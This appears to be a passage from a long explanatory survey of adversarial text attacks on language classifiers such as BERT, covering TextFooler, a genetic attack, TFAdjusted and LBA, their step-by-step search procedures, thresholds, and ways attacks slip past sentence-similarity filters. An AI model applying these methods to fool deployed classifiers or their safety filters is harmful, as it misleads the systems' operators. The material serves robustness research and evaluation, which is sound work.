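# Natural adversarial text examples that change one linguistic property at a time

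## What an adversarial text example is, and which properties of language it can change

An adversarial text example is text altered so that a language model gets it wrong, although a person would still read it correctly. The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers found that pixel changes too faint to see could make a classifier mistake one object for another. In text, a reader can see every swapped letter or word, so researchers who applied the idea to language had to decide which visible changes count as harmless.

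Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the example of a film review that reads "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, correctly labels the review negative when adapted to sort reviews into positive and negative. Changing "film" to "films" makes the label positive, though a reader would still see the review as negative. Because the edit only makes one noun plural, the error points to a fairly specific weakness in the model. Most published methods swap whole words, and a single swap can change the meaning, grammar and tone together, so nobody can tell which change caused the error.

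### The formal definition and the parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues define the target model, which the attack is meant to mislead, as a function $F:\mathcal{X}\to\mathcal{Y}$ from inputs to outputs. The attack starts from an input $x$ that $F$ handles correctly and looks for a changed version $x_{adv}$. The change is called the perturbation. A goal function $G(F, x_{adv})$ is true when the model has failed in the way the attacker wanted, and constraints $C_1 \dots C_n$ are each true or false of the pair $(x, x_{adv})$. An adversarial example is an $x_{adv}$ for which $G$ and every $C_i$ are true. The attack success rate is the share of correctly handled inputs for which a method finds an adversarial example.

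The constraints approximate human judgement, and can do so poorly. A typical $C_i$ turns both texts into vectors and checks that the vectors point in nearly the same direction; another runs a grammar checker. A text can pass all of these checks and still have a different correct answer from the original, so it is useful to reserve the word "valid" for examples that keep the original's correct answer and intended meaning. Preserving the meaning does not always preserve the correct answer. Morris and colleagues point out that replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the sense of a passage but changes the right answer if the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English.

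*TextAttack* (2020), which describes a software library for building such attacks, divides each attack into four parts:

- The goal function decides what counts as a failure, for instance any wrong label or one particular wrong label.
- The transformation proposes candidates, that is, replacement words or sentences.
- The constraints throw out candidates that differ too much from the original.
- The search method queries the target model and picks which of the remaining candidates to use, and where.

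An attack's goal need not involve labels. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on an English-to-German translation system in which changing "100°F" to "102°F" makes the German text read "22°C". Candidate replacements can come from a thesaurus, a list of common misspellings, nearby words in an embedding space (a map that places words used in similar contexts close together), or another language model's guesses at what would fit the gap. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) calls the candidates that satisfy the constraints the "search space" and distinguishes it from the algorithm that explores it. Most of the problems discussed below lie in what the search space contains.

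### Six properties of one sentence

The table shows six changes to the sentence "The doctor returned my call." Each targets a different linguistic property, and the table lists what else changes as a result.

| Property | Changed sentence | What else moves |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | The docter returned my call. | Nothing, for a human reader |
| Inflection | The doctor return my call. | The time of the event is less clear |
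| Word choice | The physician returned my call. | The tone is slightly more formal |
| Sentence structure | My call was returned by the doctor. | The emphasis shifts, and "was" and "by" come in |
| Meaning | The doctor ignored my call. | One word is different |
| Register | The doc returned my call. | One word is shorter |

Inflection changes a word's form to mark tense, number or person without making a new word. Register is the level of formality. The list roughly follows the levels that linguists use. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2021) give a much longer version in *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems*, grouped into orthography, morphology, lexicon, semantics, syntax, and discourse and pragmatics. They call each entry a "dimension". The orthography entries include hyphenation, emojis and the difference between "favor" and "favour".

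The third column shows why it is hard to change one property at a time. A writer can change spelling without affecting the other properties, but can rarely do this with register or meaning, because changing either requires changing the words or their arrangement. Methods can therefore only approximate a single-property perturbation. Since it is often impossible to keep the other five of the six properties exactly the same, the practical question is how much they changed and whether those changes could explain the model's error.

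Word-swapping attacks can change several linguistic properties at once. In one case that Morris and colleagues collected, an attack replaced "great" with "gargantuan" in the positive review "Great character interaction", and BERT's label went from positive to negative. The swap changed the meaning as well as the word choice, because "great" was praise and "gargantuan" is about size. It also changed the register from plain to faintly comic. BERT may handle unusual vocabulary badly, or it may have responded reasonably to the loss of praise.

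### Why one test cannot separate two changes

Suppose a clinic uses a model to sort patients' comments into satisfied and dissatisfied, and an attack turns "The doctor returned my call" into "The doctor repays my call". The tense has changed and so has the verb. Let $p(t,v)$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct label, where $t=1$ if the tense has changed and $v=1$ if the verb has. The effect of the tense alone is $A = p(1,0)-p(0,0)$ and the effect of the verb alone is $B = p(0,1)-p(0,0)$. The attack measures neither. It measures

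$$p(1,1)-p(0,0) = A + B + I,$$

where $I = p(1,1)-p(1,0)-p(0,1)+p(0,0)$ is the interaction, the part of the damage that appears only when both changes are present. That is one equation with three unknowns. The invented figures below show three models that behave very differently and that the attack cannot tell apart, because it sees only the first and last rows.

| Verb in the sentence | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
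|---|---|---|---|
| returned | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| returns | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| repaid | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| repays | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Model 3 fails only because of the change in tense. Model 2 handles either change alone but fails when they are combined. In Model 1, the two effects add up, but neither is large enough to push the probability below one half, so the label flips only when both changes are made. Each model would need a different repair.

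The remedy is to test the middle rows too. A complete set of tests for $k$ properties needs $2^k$ versions of every sentence, which is eight for three properties and sixty-four for all six. Some of these versions do not exist. Changing a word can leave the meaning roughly the same ("answered my call"), but the meaning cannot change while the words and their order stay the same, unless the sentence is ambiguous.

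In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) address the general form of this problem for a related question, how a property of a text affects its readers. They split a text into the property of interest, $a$, and everything else, $a^c$. The isolated effect of the property is the average of $Y(1,a^c)-Y(0,a^c)$, where $Y$ is the reader's response and the rest of the text follows the same distribution in both terms. In ordinary text these distributions differ, because linguistic properties are correlated. For example, machine-written texts with factual errors may also be more inflammatory, so a plain comparison mixes some of the effect of the inflammatory tone into the estimated effect of the errors. The estimate also requires overlap, meaning that both values of the property must be possible whatever the rest of the text looks like. Lin and colleagues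 find that a richer description of the rest of the text leaves out less, but also makes it more likely that nearly all texts fitting a given description have the property, or that nearly all lack it. Designers of single-property perturbations face a similar trade-off, because the more tightly they constrain the rest of a sentence, the fewer alternative sentences remain.

One reasonable objection to isolating properties is that some rarely occur alone. *Text-Transport* (2023) observes that optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion, and that the effect of optimism alone may be hard to interpret, so it estimates the two together. That seems right for studying how people react to real texts, but it is less useful for finding out why a model failed, because the joint effect doesn't show which property caused the failure.

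A capable language model asked to change one property of a text may change others as well. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of rewriting on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers took film reviews and put typing errors into up to a set share of the words, but only in reviews that began with a vowel. They then told GPT-4o to rewrite each review, changing only whether it began with a vowel. That change should have almost no effect on the score. But GPT-4o also corrected the typing errors, so comparing originals with rewrites made it look as if an initial vowel lowered the score. In one case with errors in 30% of the words, the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite. The more errors the researchers had planted, the larger the apparent effect of the vowel.

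They fix this by having GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite and comparing the two versions. Neither version has typing errors, so the unwanted correction cancels out, and the estimated effect stayed near zero however many errors they added. The proof that this works assumes that the unwanted changes add to the score independently of the target property. In the notation above, rewriting twice removes $B$ but assumes that $I$ is zero. Other researchers have relied on manual checks instead. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) acknowledges that a prompt may not really change one aspect of language and preserve the others, and reports that manual checks of its data found no significant bias.

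### What the search selects

In an adversarial attack, the side effects of a change don't average out over many examples as random noise would, because the search selects candidates by how the target model responds to them. Each candidate does some damage through the intended change and some through its side effects, and the search measures only the total. If the candidates are all decent synonyms but differ a lot in how rare, odd or misleading they are, the search will tend to select the rarest, oddest or most misleading one that the constraints allow. A side effect that is uncommon among the candidates can therefore be very common among the successful examples.

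*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) examined the replacement words used by four attacks on BERT. The replacements tended to have low similarity to the original words, and in three of the four attacks they also tended to be rare in the training data. One of the attacks, TextFooler, takes its candidates from a word's neighbours in an embedding space. On a set of news articles, the words it replaced had a median of 736 occurrences in the training data, while the words it inserted had a median of 18. On Yelp reviews, the medians were 4,240 and 19.

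These figures compare the new words with the words they replaced, though, not with the candidates that the search did not choose. Almost any synonym of a common word is rarer than the word itself, so part of the gap would appear even if the search chose at random. Random choice is a less likely explanation for another of their measurements. On Yelp, BERT-Attack, which uses BERT itself to propose candidates and checks their meaning only loosely, inserted fairly common words (median 3,398 occurrences). Of the words it removed, 75% had their highest relative frequency in reviews of the correct class, compared with 36% of the words it inserted. With two classes, random choice should give about 50%, and probably more for words proposed to fit the context, so the search seems to have picked words that are more typical of the wrong class.

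Hauser and colleagues suggest that BERT-Attack doesn't need rare words because its loose constraints leave it more damaging options, while stricter attacks must resort to words unfamiliar to the model. If they are right, tightening the constraint on one property shifts some of the damage to properties that are still unconstrained. Tighter constraints also make attacks less successful overall. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

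### Three senses of "natural"

Papers on adversarial text often promise natural examples, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

"Natural" most often means fluent. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, objected that deployed classifiers were unlikely to meet most adversarial inputs, and set out to produce legible, grammatical ones. They trained a generator on human-written sentences, searched its internal space near the point representing the original sentence, and decoded points into English until one changed the classifier's output. In one case, the classifier had to decide whether a sentence followed from the premise that a man in jean shorts is grilling. The original sentence, "The man is walking his dog", contradicts the premise. The method changed it to "The man is walking by the dog", and the classifier's answer changed from contradiction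 to entailment. The new sentence is good English but describes a different event, so fluency is weak evidence that only one property changed.

A second meaning is that the text is plausible for some group of writers. "The doctor return my call" fails a grammar checker, but someone learning English could easily write it. What a reader finds suspicious also depends on the setting, and Morris and colleagues contrast a kindergartner's homework with an academic paper. Text can fit either this meaning or the first without fitting the other. "Gargantuan character interaction" breaks no rule of grammar, but it is hard to imagine a reviewer writing it.

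The third and strictest meaning is that the change comes from real use. Roth and colleagues describe two ways of imitating human typing errors. One replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, which is plausible, but nobody has checked that anyone has made that typo in that word. The other uses real misspellings, such as "acheive", that researchers have collected from the edit histories of documents. Even then, the error usually ends up in a sentence whose author spelled the word correctly, so there is evidence for the change but not for the whole text. Tan and colleagues have the same concern about dialect. They doubt that a program which generates African American English could guarantee that speakers of that variety would use every sentence it produces.

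### Average-case and worst-case tests

Tan and colleagues propose keeping the search that makes adversarial attacks powerful, but limiting it to changes along one dimension. The tester chooses the dimension and specifies a distribution of changes along it. For each input, the program draws a set of candidates from that distribution and runs the target model on all of them. An average-case test records the candidates' mean score, while a worst-case test records the lowest score and also keeps the candidate that caused it. Both tests then average the recorded scores over the whole dataset. Without the average-case test and the restriction to one dimension, the procedure is an ordinary adversarial attack.

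Designing a worst-case test only requires knowing which variants are possible, while an average-case test also requires knowing how often each variant occurs among the people who will use the system. For many dialects and groups of learners, nobody has good figures on this. Tan and colleagues recommend setting pass marks in terms of the gap between the two tests' results.

Whether a perturbation is valid depends on the task as well as the text. Their example is a program that marks school essays in Singapore, where many pupils do not speak English at home. A missing verb ending should make no difference when the program marks a history answer for content, so inflection is a fair dimension to attack. But if the program is marking grammar, the missing ending should lower the score, so an attack that removes endings would change the correct score.

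Tan and colleagues claim that comparing worst cases with other cases along a single dimension will probably teach engineers more about a model than unconstrained adversarial examples do. They offer no experiment to support this, but it follows fairly directly from the two problems above. When only one property can change, a failure has fewer possible causes to separate, and the search has fewer side effects to exploit. Some side effects remain, because an attack that may change only inflections will pick the ones that blur the meaning most if blurring the meaning is what makes the model fail.

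They also describe the worst-case result as a valid lower bound on performance along the dimension. That holds only if the program tries every candidate. If it tries only a sample, it may miss the worst candidate, and the true worst case could be lower than the measured result.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *The King is Naked*, reach a similar position by criticising how the field defines robustness. The usual definition, borrowed from work on images, takes the vector $x$ for a text and asks that the model give the same output for every $x'$ with $\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \varepsilon$, that is, everywhere inside a small ball. They raise several problems with this:

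- Nearly all the points in the ball correspond to no word, so a model can fail the test on inputs that nobody could type.
- The ball covers word-for-word swaps such as "the film was nice" for "the movie was good", but it leaves out a paraphrase like "an enjoyable thriller".
- "Good" and "bad" often sit close together in these spaces, because people use them in the same contexts, so a model that ignores small distances may have to ignore the difference between praise and blame.

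They propose defining robustness by linguistic rules instead. A rule rewrites a text so that it shows some phenomenon, such as negation or sarcasm. A model is robust to the rule if its accuracy falls by no more than a small tolerance on the rewritten texts. If the rule changes the correct answer, as negation does, the model has to change its answer too. This definition is broader than that of an adversarial example, where the correct answer stays the same.

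In their experiments, small networks trained to be robust inside a ball were right on 39% to 50% of template-made reviews containing a negation, compared with 38% to 40% for ordinary networks of the same kinds. BERT, which had no special training for robustness, scored 79%, but it also differs from the small networks in size and in how much text it learned from, so we can't tell from this comparison why it did better. The small networks' results suggest that robustness to small movements in word space helps little with handling negation.

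## TextFooler: replacing words with their neighbours in an embedding space

TextFooler swaps words in a text until a classifier gives the wrong label. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented it as a simple baseline for other attacks, and researchers were still using it that way in 2026. It was intended to change the choice of words while preserving meaning and grammar, but it often changes all three, mostly because it chooses replacements by their closeness to the original words in an embedding space.

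### Word embeddings and counter-fitting

An embedding space places each word by giving it a vector, usually of a few hundred numbers, which a training program sets from a large body of text. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

Opposites such as "good" and "bad" often end up close together in an embedding space. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) found that the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used embedding, were "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". An attack that treated these as synonyms could change "an expensive hotel" to "an inexpensive hotel".

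Counter-fitting, their remedy, adjusts the vectors of an existing embedding. It needs a list $A$ of antonym pairs and a list $S$ of synonym pairs, and they took 12,802 and 31,828 of these from existing databases. Let $d$ be the distance $1-\cos$ between two words before the adjustment and $d'$ the distance after it. The program then looks for new vectors that minimise

$$\sum_{(u,w)\in A}\max(0,\,1-d'_{uw})\;+\sum_{(u,w)\in S}d'_{uw}\;+\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\max(0,\,d'_{ij}-d_{ij}).$$

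The first sum penalises antonyms that are less than a right angle apart, and the second penalises any distance between synonyms. The third penalises increases in the distance between a word and its original close neighbours $N(i)$, to preserve what the embedding had learned from text. After counter-fitting, "cheaper" and "inexpensive" were no longer among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive".

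Mrkšić and colleagues tested the new vectors on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have ranked by similarity of meaning. The correlation between GloVe's ranking and the human one rose from 0.41 to 0.58. With a better starting embedding, it rose from 0.69 to 0.74. For comparison, a single person's ranking has an average correlation of 0.78 with the group's. Counter-fitting did not correct every error, and the embedding still treated "bride" and "groom", and "breakfast" and "dinner", as near-synonyms.

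The formula does not account for grammar, so the new neighbours of "expensive" include the verb "afford", and those of "east" are "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly". This hardly mattered for the original purpose of helping a dialogue system recognise that someone asking for a "pricey" restaurant wants an expensive one. Mrkšić and colleagues even wanted the system to treat "moderate" and "moderately" as equivalent. But an attack has to put the neighbour back into a sentence, where the difference between an adjective and an adverb matters.

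### How TextFooler builds an example

TextFooler cannot see inside the target model. It can only send texts to it and read off the label and the probability of each label. It works as follows:

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the label, it adds the rise in the probability of the new label. It ranks the words by this score and drops function words such as "the".
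2. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it collects up to 50 neighbours in the counter-fitted space with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
3. It discards neighbours that a tagging program assigns to a different part of speech.
4. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and turns the old and new sentences into vectors with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model from Google. If the vectors differ too much, it discards the candidate.
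5. It runs the target model on whatever is left. If any candidates change the label, it uses the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the one that lowers the probability of the correct label most and goes on to the next word.

This is a greedy search, meaning that it never goes back to reconsider a swap.

Much of the attack's success comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT still labelled 68.3% of short film reviews correctly, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. Removing the sentence check lowered accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2%, so the check prevents some attacks from succeeding.

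The paper's own example of the check shows that a bad replacement can still pass it. A reviewer had called a film "a south of the border melrose place". TextFooler replaced "place" with "mise" without the check and with "spot" with it. "Spot" is a much better synonym, but Melrose Place is a television series, and the replacement loses the reference to it.

The released program also differs from the published description. The programmers who rebuilt TextFooler for the TextAttack library concluded that the code required a minimum cosine similarity of 0.5 between words, which is looser than the published 0.7. Their version also lets nouns and verbs replace each other. They found that the code for the sentence check leaves out a division by π, which made the check stricter than published because the limit was half a radian, or about 29 degrees, instead of a right angle.

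A possibly more important detail is that the sentence check in the published pseudocode compares each new version with the previous version, not with the original. TextAttack's copy does the same. A dozen small changes can therefore each pass the check and still add up to a large one.

### The earlier genetic attack

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, had already used counter-fitted vectors in an attack. Their search imitates natural selection. The program makes 60 altered copies of a text, each with one swap, and scores them by the probability the target model gives the wrong label. To produce the next generation, it picks pairs of parents, favouring copies with higher scores. Each child takes each of its words from one parent or the other at random, and the program then makes one more swap in the child. The best copy always passes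 to the next generation. The search stops when a copy fools the model or after 20 generations.

| | Genetic attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours considered for each word | 8 | 50 |
| Minimum cosine similarity between words | 0.75 | 0.7 in the paper, 0.5 in the code |
| Check on the context | A language model picks the 4 likeliest | Part-of-speech tag, then sentence encoder |
| Search | Population of 60 texts | One word at a time |
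| Limit on words changed | 20% of a review, 25% of a short sentence | None |

The 0.75 figure comes from Morris and colleagues, who also show that the genetic attack's limit on distance is equivalent to a limit on cosine similarity.

In one negative review, the genetic attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" twice and "horrifying" once, "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". The target model's prediction changed from negative with 78% probability to positive with 59.8%. Any reader would still call the review negative, so in that sense the attack worked. But "horrific" is stronger than "terrible", and "youngsters" is less casual than "kids". The attack also introduced a grammatical error, because "the one part I regarded slightly funny" needs an "as". Even TextFooler's part-of-speech check would have allowed this swap, since "considered" and "regarded" are both past-tense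 verbs.

### The original success figures

The first results, from 2018 and 2019, looked alarming. Alzantot and colleagues reported success rates of 97% on IMDB film reviews and 70% on SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They attacked small networks of a kind that BERT soon replaced. Jin and colleagues reported 99.7% and 95.8% on the same datasets, and changed only 5.1% of the words in the IMDB reviews, compared with 14.7% for Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack. BERT did little better than the older models. Under Jin and colleagues' attack, its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB, from 97.0% to 6.6% on Yelp reviews and from 89.4% to 4.0% on SNLI.

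The two SNLI figures are not really comparable because the genetic attack had to turn "entailment" into "contradiction" or the reverse, while TextFooler could aim for any wrong label, and the target models were different. Morris and colleagues later ran both searches on BERT with the same constraints. With TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of short film reviews and TextFooler's greedy search on 91.1%, so TextFooler's apparent lead had come from accepting worse candidates. However, the genetic search needed over 40 times as many queries.

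Both teams asked people to check the results. In the study of the genetic attack, 20 volunteers gave altered reviews the original label 92.3% of the time. They rated the difference between the two versions at 2.23 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). Jin and colleagues' judges gave the original and altered texts the same label for 92% of film reviews and 85% of SNLI sentences. They also rated grammar almost as highly after the attack as before it. For the reviews, the rating fell from 4.22 to 4.01 out of 5.

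Jin and colleagues nevertheless listed three kinds of error in their output. "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other", which uses the wrong sense of "show" and the wrong verb form. "Biking" became "motorcycle", because "biking" can be a noun. "A kid is running" became "a girl is running", which no longer follows from a premise about a kid in a red hat.

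### "Riveting", "romantic" and "ride"

Morris and colleagues found worse cases. In one, a positive review said that Mick Jagger, Tom Stoppard and the director Michael Apted deliver "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed the quoted phrase to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's label became negative.

Changing "riveting" to "baffling" keeps the grammar intact, since both are adjectives ending in "-ing", but turns praise into a complaint. Changing "romantic" to "sappy" does the same and also lowers the register, because "sappy" is slang. Changing "ride" to "motorbike" keeps the sentence structure, since both are singular nouns, but the reviewer used "ride" as a metaphor for the experience of watching the film, and a motorbike is a ride only in the sense of a vehicle.

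It is hard to call BERT's answer a mistake. A reader who saw only the new sentence would probably guess that the reviewer disliked the film, so the example is not valid.

Even if a reader would still have taken the review as positive, BERT's error would have several possible causes. A greedy search makes one swap at a time, so it tests some of the intermediate versions, but it follows only one path through the eight possible combinations. It can show that the last swap changed BERT's prediction once the other two were in place, but not whether that swap would have been enough alone.

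### The audit

To find out how common such cases were, Morris and colleagues showed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset. Ten workers saw each pair of texts and rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues required an average of 4 ("agree").

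TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. On average, people were unsure whether TextFooler had kept the meaning, and leaned towards thinking the genetic attack had not. They also disagreed a good deal, with only about five of the ten people choosing the most popular answer on a typical pair.

These ratings are much less favourable than the ones in the original papers, and the wording of the question is a likely reason. The earlier studies asked how similar two texts were. Two long reviews that differ in a few words are similar in an obvious way even if one of those words reverses the verdict. (A later section covers larger studies of what readers notice.)

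Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler scored higher than the genetic attack because TextFooler has a sentence check. That is plausible, but in the original experiments the genetic attack also changed nearly three times as many words in each IMDB review, which could explain the gap too.

To check grammar, they ran every pair through LanguageTool, a free proofreading program. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's perturbations and 32% of the genetic attack's. The abstract instead says that 38% of perturbations (altered texts, not swapped words) introduce grammatical errors. The paper doesn't show the calculation behind the 38%, but it is probably the unweighted average of TextFooler's rates on five datasets, which is 37.8%. The introduction separately reports a 39% rise in the number of errors.

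All of these rates depend heavily on the length of the text. TextFooler's was 61.2% on Yelp and 52.8% on IMDB, but between 20.1% and 28.3% on the three single-sentence datasets. The attack has more chances to make an error in a long review because, going by Jin and colleagues' averages, it changes more than a dozen words in a typical Yelp or IMDB review and only one to three in a single sentence.

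The kinds of error are more revealing than the totals. Across 3,115 examples from the two attacks, some errors that people rarely make became common:

| Error | In the originals | After the attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb form after words like "can't" | 25 | 328 | "i can't compares" |
| "A" before a plural | 20 | 294 | "a grates, lanky flick" |
| Wrong verb form after "to" | 2 | 123 | "want to knew" |
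| Wrong verb form after "they" | 7 | 78 | "they does" |

Most of these are errors of inflection. Different forms of a verb have similar meanings and are close together in the embedding, and the part-of-speech check evidently doesn't distinguish "know" from "knew". Both attacks therefore changed inflections as well as words, although neither was designed to.

The workers also labelled a mix of short film reviews as real or computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time for TextFooler, compared with 50% for guessing.

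### TFAdjusted

Morris and colleagues then developed TFAdjusted, which keeps TextFooler's search but tightens its constraints. To set the limit for single words, they showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve the meaning of a sentence. Based on the answers, they raised the minimum cosine similarity from 0.5 to 0.9. For whole sentences, they switched to a version of BERT trained to judge similarity, tried five thresholds with human raters and chose 0.98. They also rejected any swap for which LanguageTool found a new error.

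| Dataset | Success before | Success after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

The attack's success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. The meaning ratings rose to about 4, though the average for Yelp was still slightly below the required level. People also found the new examples harder to spot and were right 58.8% of the time.

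Most of the fall came from the limit on single words. When Morris and colleagues removed that limit and kept the rest, success rose again to between 52.9% and 87.1%. Removing only the sentence check brought it to between 22.9% and 45.0%. Removing only the grammar checker added less than two percentage points on each dataset. TextFooler had evidently been relying on words that were only loosely related to the ones they replaced.

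Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. The low success rates only partly support this, because a limit of 0.9 also removes many good synonyms. On short film reviews, TFAdjusted made about 27 queries per text, compared with TextFooler's 77, so it had far fewer options to try. Some of the reviews it failed on may well have a harmless rewording that would fool BERT.

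The example that opens their paper, in which "film" becomes "films", is a successful TFAdjusted attack that changes only an inflection. But TFAdjusted is designed to substitute synonyms, and it produced an inflection by accident because a noun and its plural are close enough in the embedding to pass a strict limit.

TFAdjusted succeeded in one of the ten randomly chosen attempts on short film reviews that Morris and colleagues list. It changed "some clever bits" to "some clever traits", where TextFooler had produced "some clever smithereens". "Traits" differs slightly in meaning from "bits". BERT had given the original label a probability of only 60.8%, so a small change was enough to alter its prediction.

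### Whether stricter filters solve the problem

The sentence check relies on a neural network, which a search can also fool. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, calls a text that fools this network a second-order adversarial example. In his example, the premise is that two bearded men are sitting side by side, and the attack changes the hypothesis from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The target model correctly changes its answer from entailment to contradiction. The similarity model does not detect the change of meaning, so an ordinary attack would record this as a failure of the target model.

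To measure how often this can happen, Morris attacked two similarity models directly. The search replaced words with their antonyms and succeeded if it changed at least three words while the similarity score stayed above the threshold. He also ran ordinary synonym attacks with the same models as filters. He then varied the threshold, plotted the synonym attack's success against the antonym attack's, and took the area under the curve. A filter would score 1 if some threshold let through all the synonym examples and none of the antonym ones.

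The Universal Sentence Encoder scored between 0.38 and 0.73 over nine combinations of dataset and target model. BERTScore, which compares texts word by word using BERT's vectors, scored between 0.29 and 0.59 and did worse in every case, although once by only 0.001. It did worse even though it agrees better with human judges when rating machine translations. Agreement with people on ordinary text is apparently a poor predictor of how well a filter works against a search that exploits its mistakes.

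Morris also found synonym examples more than twice as often as antonym ones, and suggests that most published adversarial examples may therefore be real failures of the target model. This seems too optimistic. Changing three words to their antonyms without lowering the score much is harder than changing a label in any way the attack allows, so the antonym attack would succeed less often even if the filters were poor. The synonym examples also came from a thesaurus that lists synonyms for every sense of a word, and he did not have people check whether the examples kept the original meaning.

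Sentence similarity may mainly reflect how much of a text has changed. Across their experiments, Jin and colleagues found that the share of words changed accounted for 94% of the variation in average similarity on classification tasks and 97% on entailment tasks. They took this to mean that both measures are useful. It also suggests that the similarity score adds little information about which words changed, although averages over whole datasets can hide differences between individual texts.

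A perfect measure of meaning would remove "baffling" and "motorbike", but the remaining examples still wouldn't necessarily change only one linguistic property. "Films" and "traits" both passed TFAdjusted's filters. A similarity score combines every kind of change into one number, so a stricter threshold reduces the total change without controlling whether it is a change of inflection, word choice or register. The choice of candidate words matters as much as the filter, and few of a word's neighbours in this space are true synonyms, as a count in the next section shows.

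### GPT-4o's ratings of later attacks

Later word-swapping attacks often work with less information than TextFooler. A hard-label attack has access only to the target model's chosen label, not its probabilities. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes a common way to start. The attack picks 30% of the positions in a text and replaces the words there with random synonyms until the label changes. It then restores as many of the original words as it can while keeping the label wrong.

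Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, also start with random synonyms and then try others at the changed positions. Their program favours positions where earlier swaps changed the label, and versions of the text that score well on a weighted mix of similarity, number of words left alone, grammar and fluency. In a restaurant review, it changed "top notch and prompt" service to "top buttocks and expeditious". "Expeditious" is a fair synonym for "prompt", though far more formal. "Buttocks" is a noun, like "notch", but not a synonym for it. Guo and colleagues present this as better than the output of rival attacks, one of which produced "top gouge".

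They also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to judge examples made to fool BERT, and they report two scores. The consistency rate, which they use as evidence about meaning, is the share of altered texts to which GPT-4o gives the original text's correct label. The fully understood rate, which they use as evidence about fluency, is the share that GPT-4o rates as fully understandable. They did not score TextFooler this way, but the four rivals are all hard-label attacks that swap words for synonyms.

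| Dataset | GPT-4o's accuracy on originals | Consistency, LBA | Consistency, four rivals | Fully understood, LBA | Fully understood, four rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 91.5% | 66.2% | 60.6–66.1% | 38.0% | 28.4–34.5% |
| News topics | 89.4% | 87.4% | 73.2–82.1% | 15.5% | 9.7–13.7% |
| Yelp | 98.4% | 94.7% | 92.0–93.0% | 32.4% | 15.6–26.0% |
| IMDB | 93.3% | 91.9% | 61.0–89.3% | 68.0% | 32.2–49.8% |

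LBA has the best scores throughout, but its lead in consistency on short film reviews is only 0.1 points. A consistency of 66.2% is poor, since guessing between the dataset's two labels would give about 50%. Either the attack changed the sentiment of many reviews or it fooled GPT-4o as well as BERT. A small human test points mainly to the first explanation. Ten volunteers labelled 50 of LBA's altered short reviews, made with a larger query budget, and were right 70.4% of the time, compared with 90.6% on IMDB.

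The consistency rate measures whether a text keeps its label, which is a weaker condition than keeping its meaning. On the news articles, GPT-4o gave the right topic for 87.4% of LBA's texts but rated only 15.5% of them as fully understandable. A few names and technical terms are enough to identify a sports report, even if the rest is garbled. Guo and colleagues don't report this rating for the original articles, so some of the low score may come from the clipped style of news summaries.

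## BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE: letting a masked language model propose the words

TextFooler looks up the same neighbours for a word in every sentence, which is how a reviewer's "ride" became a "motorbike". BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE, all from 2020, replaced this lookup with a masked language model, a program that predicts a word from the words around it. The new candidates tend to suit the grammar of the sentence better, but a candidate that fits the sentence can still reverse its meaning.

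### Gap-filling and reconstruction

BERT is a masked language model before it is adapted to a task such as sorting reviews. Google trained it to predict hidden words in ordinary text. An attack can get candidate words from it by gap-filling or by reconstruction.

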